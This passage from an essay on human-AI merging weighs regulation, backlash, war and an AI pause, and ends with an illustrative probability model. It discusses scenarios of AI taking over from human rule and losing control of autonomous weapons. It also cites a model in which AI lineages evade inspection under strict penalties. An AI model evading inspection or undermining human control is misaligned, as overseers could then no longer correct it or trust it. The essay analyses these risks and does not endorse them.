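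One death could delay that permission for years. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He could easily have survived, since other patients in the trial did. Regulators stopped the university's trials, and the field lost money and public trust. Gene therapy research slowed but continued, and the FDA first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017, though technical problems also caused much of the delay.

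A similar delay would matter more for implants if AI overtook people in the meantime, but less if another country carried on, and China probably would. In 2025 seven Chinese government departments published a joint plan for brain-computer interfaces that called for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally important companies by 2030. China has since approved the NEO implant for ordinary clinical use. If American regulators became much stricter, patients and investors might go to China, and American politicians would then worry about falling behind. Approval rules therefore seem more likely to affect where and when people merge with machines than whether they do.

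According to a press release from the German science news service idw, Rainey and Hochberg think that whether humans and AI merge into a new evolutionary entity depends less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. This is plausible if governments can resist competitive pressure, which is doubtful on the structural view.

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, by margins too wide for a few chance events to have reversed the result. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale says that AI was a newly prominent issue. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Strong AI legislation has nevertheless become much more likely, the article says, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

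The effect would depend on the law's terms. Limits on the most powerful AI models would give neurotechnology more time to develop. A requirement that people make certain decisions would help unmerged people stay in control and give them less reason to merge. A later Congress could repeal either law, but laws often survive when they create a group that benefits from them. France reorganised its notaries under Napoleon, for example, and home buyers there still have to use one. A rule that created well-paid jobs for human supervisors might last for the same reason, even after the supervisors were no longer useful.

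### Backlash and war

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis forecast a war over "artilects", his term for godlike artificial intellects. He expected humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who think they are too dangerous. A third group, the Cyborgists, would want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. De Garis thought the Terrans would have to attack before the others became too powerful, and that the war could kill billions of people late this century.

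If de Garis is right about who would side with whom, a popular revolt against AI would also hinder merging. The Terrans would see the Cyborgists as enemies, and a ban on implants that show up on a scan is easier to enforce than a ban on using chatbots. A successful revolt would favour people who neither merged with machines nor depended on advanced AI.

In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres argues that enthusiasts for a world run by AI have not thought about how the transition from human rule would happen. Torres thinks almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive want AI to take over, and doubts that more information would change their minds. Torres is describing what might happen, and recommends no response beyond debate and persuasion.

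Public opposition is real, but it doesn't necessarily lead to war. People usually fight over something they can see, such as a new law or an invading army. The insurer slowly became unable to work without AI, and no single event in that process gave people an obvious reason to rebel. De Garis's war seems more likely if a company or government announces a handover than if dependence grows gradually.

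An ordinary war between countries could have a larger effect. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war over the island could set AI back by years, with less harm to progress in brain surgery. But war also makes governments take risks. Hendrycks imagines commanders who might reasonably accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons because they expect certain defeat if they hold back and the enemy doesn't.

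Shulman's analysis is just as discouraging for anyone who hopes that emulation would keep people in charge. A surprise attack that won a war but killed 90 per cent of the attacker's population would be a disaster for a country of emulated individuals, but a superorganism might accept those losses because it could replace its dead with new copies.

Very small accidents can determine whether a war starts, but whether the effects last depends on who wins and what they build afterwards. If one side became strong enough to run the whole world, competition would stop and its leaders' preferences about merging could last for a very long time. If several powers survived, they would probably go back to competing, perhaps with fewer restrictions on AI than before.

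### A pause in AI

A pause would change the order of arrival on purpose, as Vie McCoy hopes to do.

A pause in AI development would have to last much longer than a year or two to do much for merging. A team in the United States began testing electrode arrays implanted in the brains of paralysed volunteers in 2004, and it took 22 years for the number of people with such implants to reach about a hundred. The implants have not made any of them more intelligent. Unless it covered only the largest general models, a pause might even slow neurotechnology, because speech implants rely on AI to decode brain signals.

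One government could start a pause, but several would have to keep it going. An accident that frightened everyone at once might persuade them to do so, but it could also discourage them if one country suspected another of cheating.

The outcome also depends on whether the restriction ever ends. Torres quotes Scott Alexander, who wants scientists to have enough time to make AI safe but thinks a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "permanent civilizational childhood". If the structural view is right, merged people would stay ahead only under a ban that never ended. During a temporary pause, they would get ahead of unmerged people, but AI would overtake both groups after the pause ended.

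Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, people can use restrictions to make AI more helpful, but the improvement gradually disappears after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding helpful systems. Very strict penalties may also lead AI lineages to evade inspection instead of behaving well.

A short pause can still have a long effect if people use it to set up rules or institutions that outlast it. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safety, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976. The experiments soon resumed, but versions of the guidelines lasted for decades. A pause in AI development might lead to an inspection system or a law that protected human control, and either could matter more than the extra time to develop neurotechnology.

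### How much could the order matter?

The invented probabilities below show how much depends on whether the structural view is right. Each is the chance of getting a merged elite that stays in control.

| | If AI surpasses people first | If neurotechnology matures first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural view wrong | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Structural view right | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

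Suppose also that neurotechnology has a 5 per cent chance of maturing first. If the structural view is wrong, the chance of a merged elite in control is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60, or 12.5 per cent. A long pause that raised neurotechnology's chance of coming first to 25 per cent would increase this to 22.5 per cent. If the structural view is right, the same pause would barely increase the chance, from 5.05 to 5.25 per cent.

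Someone who isn't sure about the structural view can combine the two rows. If s is the probability that it is right, and the pause makes neurotechnology more likely to come first by an amount p, the chance of a merged elite in control rises by

increase = p × [(1 − s) × 50 + s × 1] percentage points

With p at 0.2, someone who thinks the structural view is 70 per cent likely to be right should expect an increase of about 3.1 points, while someone who thinks it is 30 per cent likely should expect about 7.1 points. They could agree about everything in the table and still disagree about whether the pause was worthwhile.

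The calculation also leaves out how long the merged elite would stay in control. If it had a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year and never regained it, about 37 per cent of the increase would remain after a century, or about 1.1 of the 3.1 points. If the elite had used AI to lock in its position, almost all of the increase would remain.
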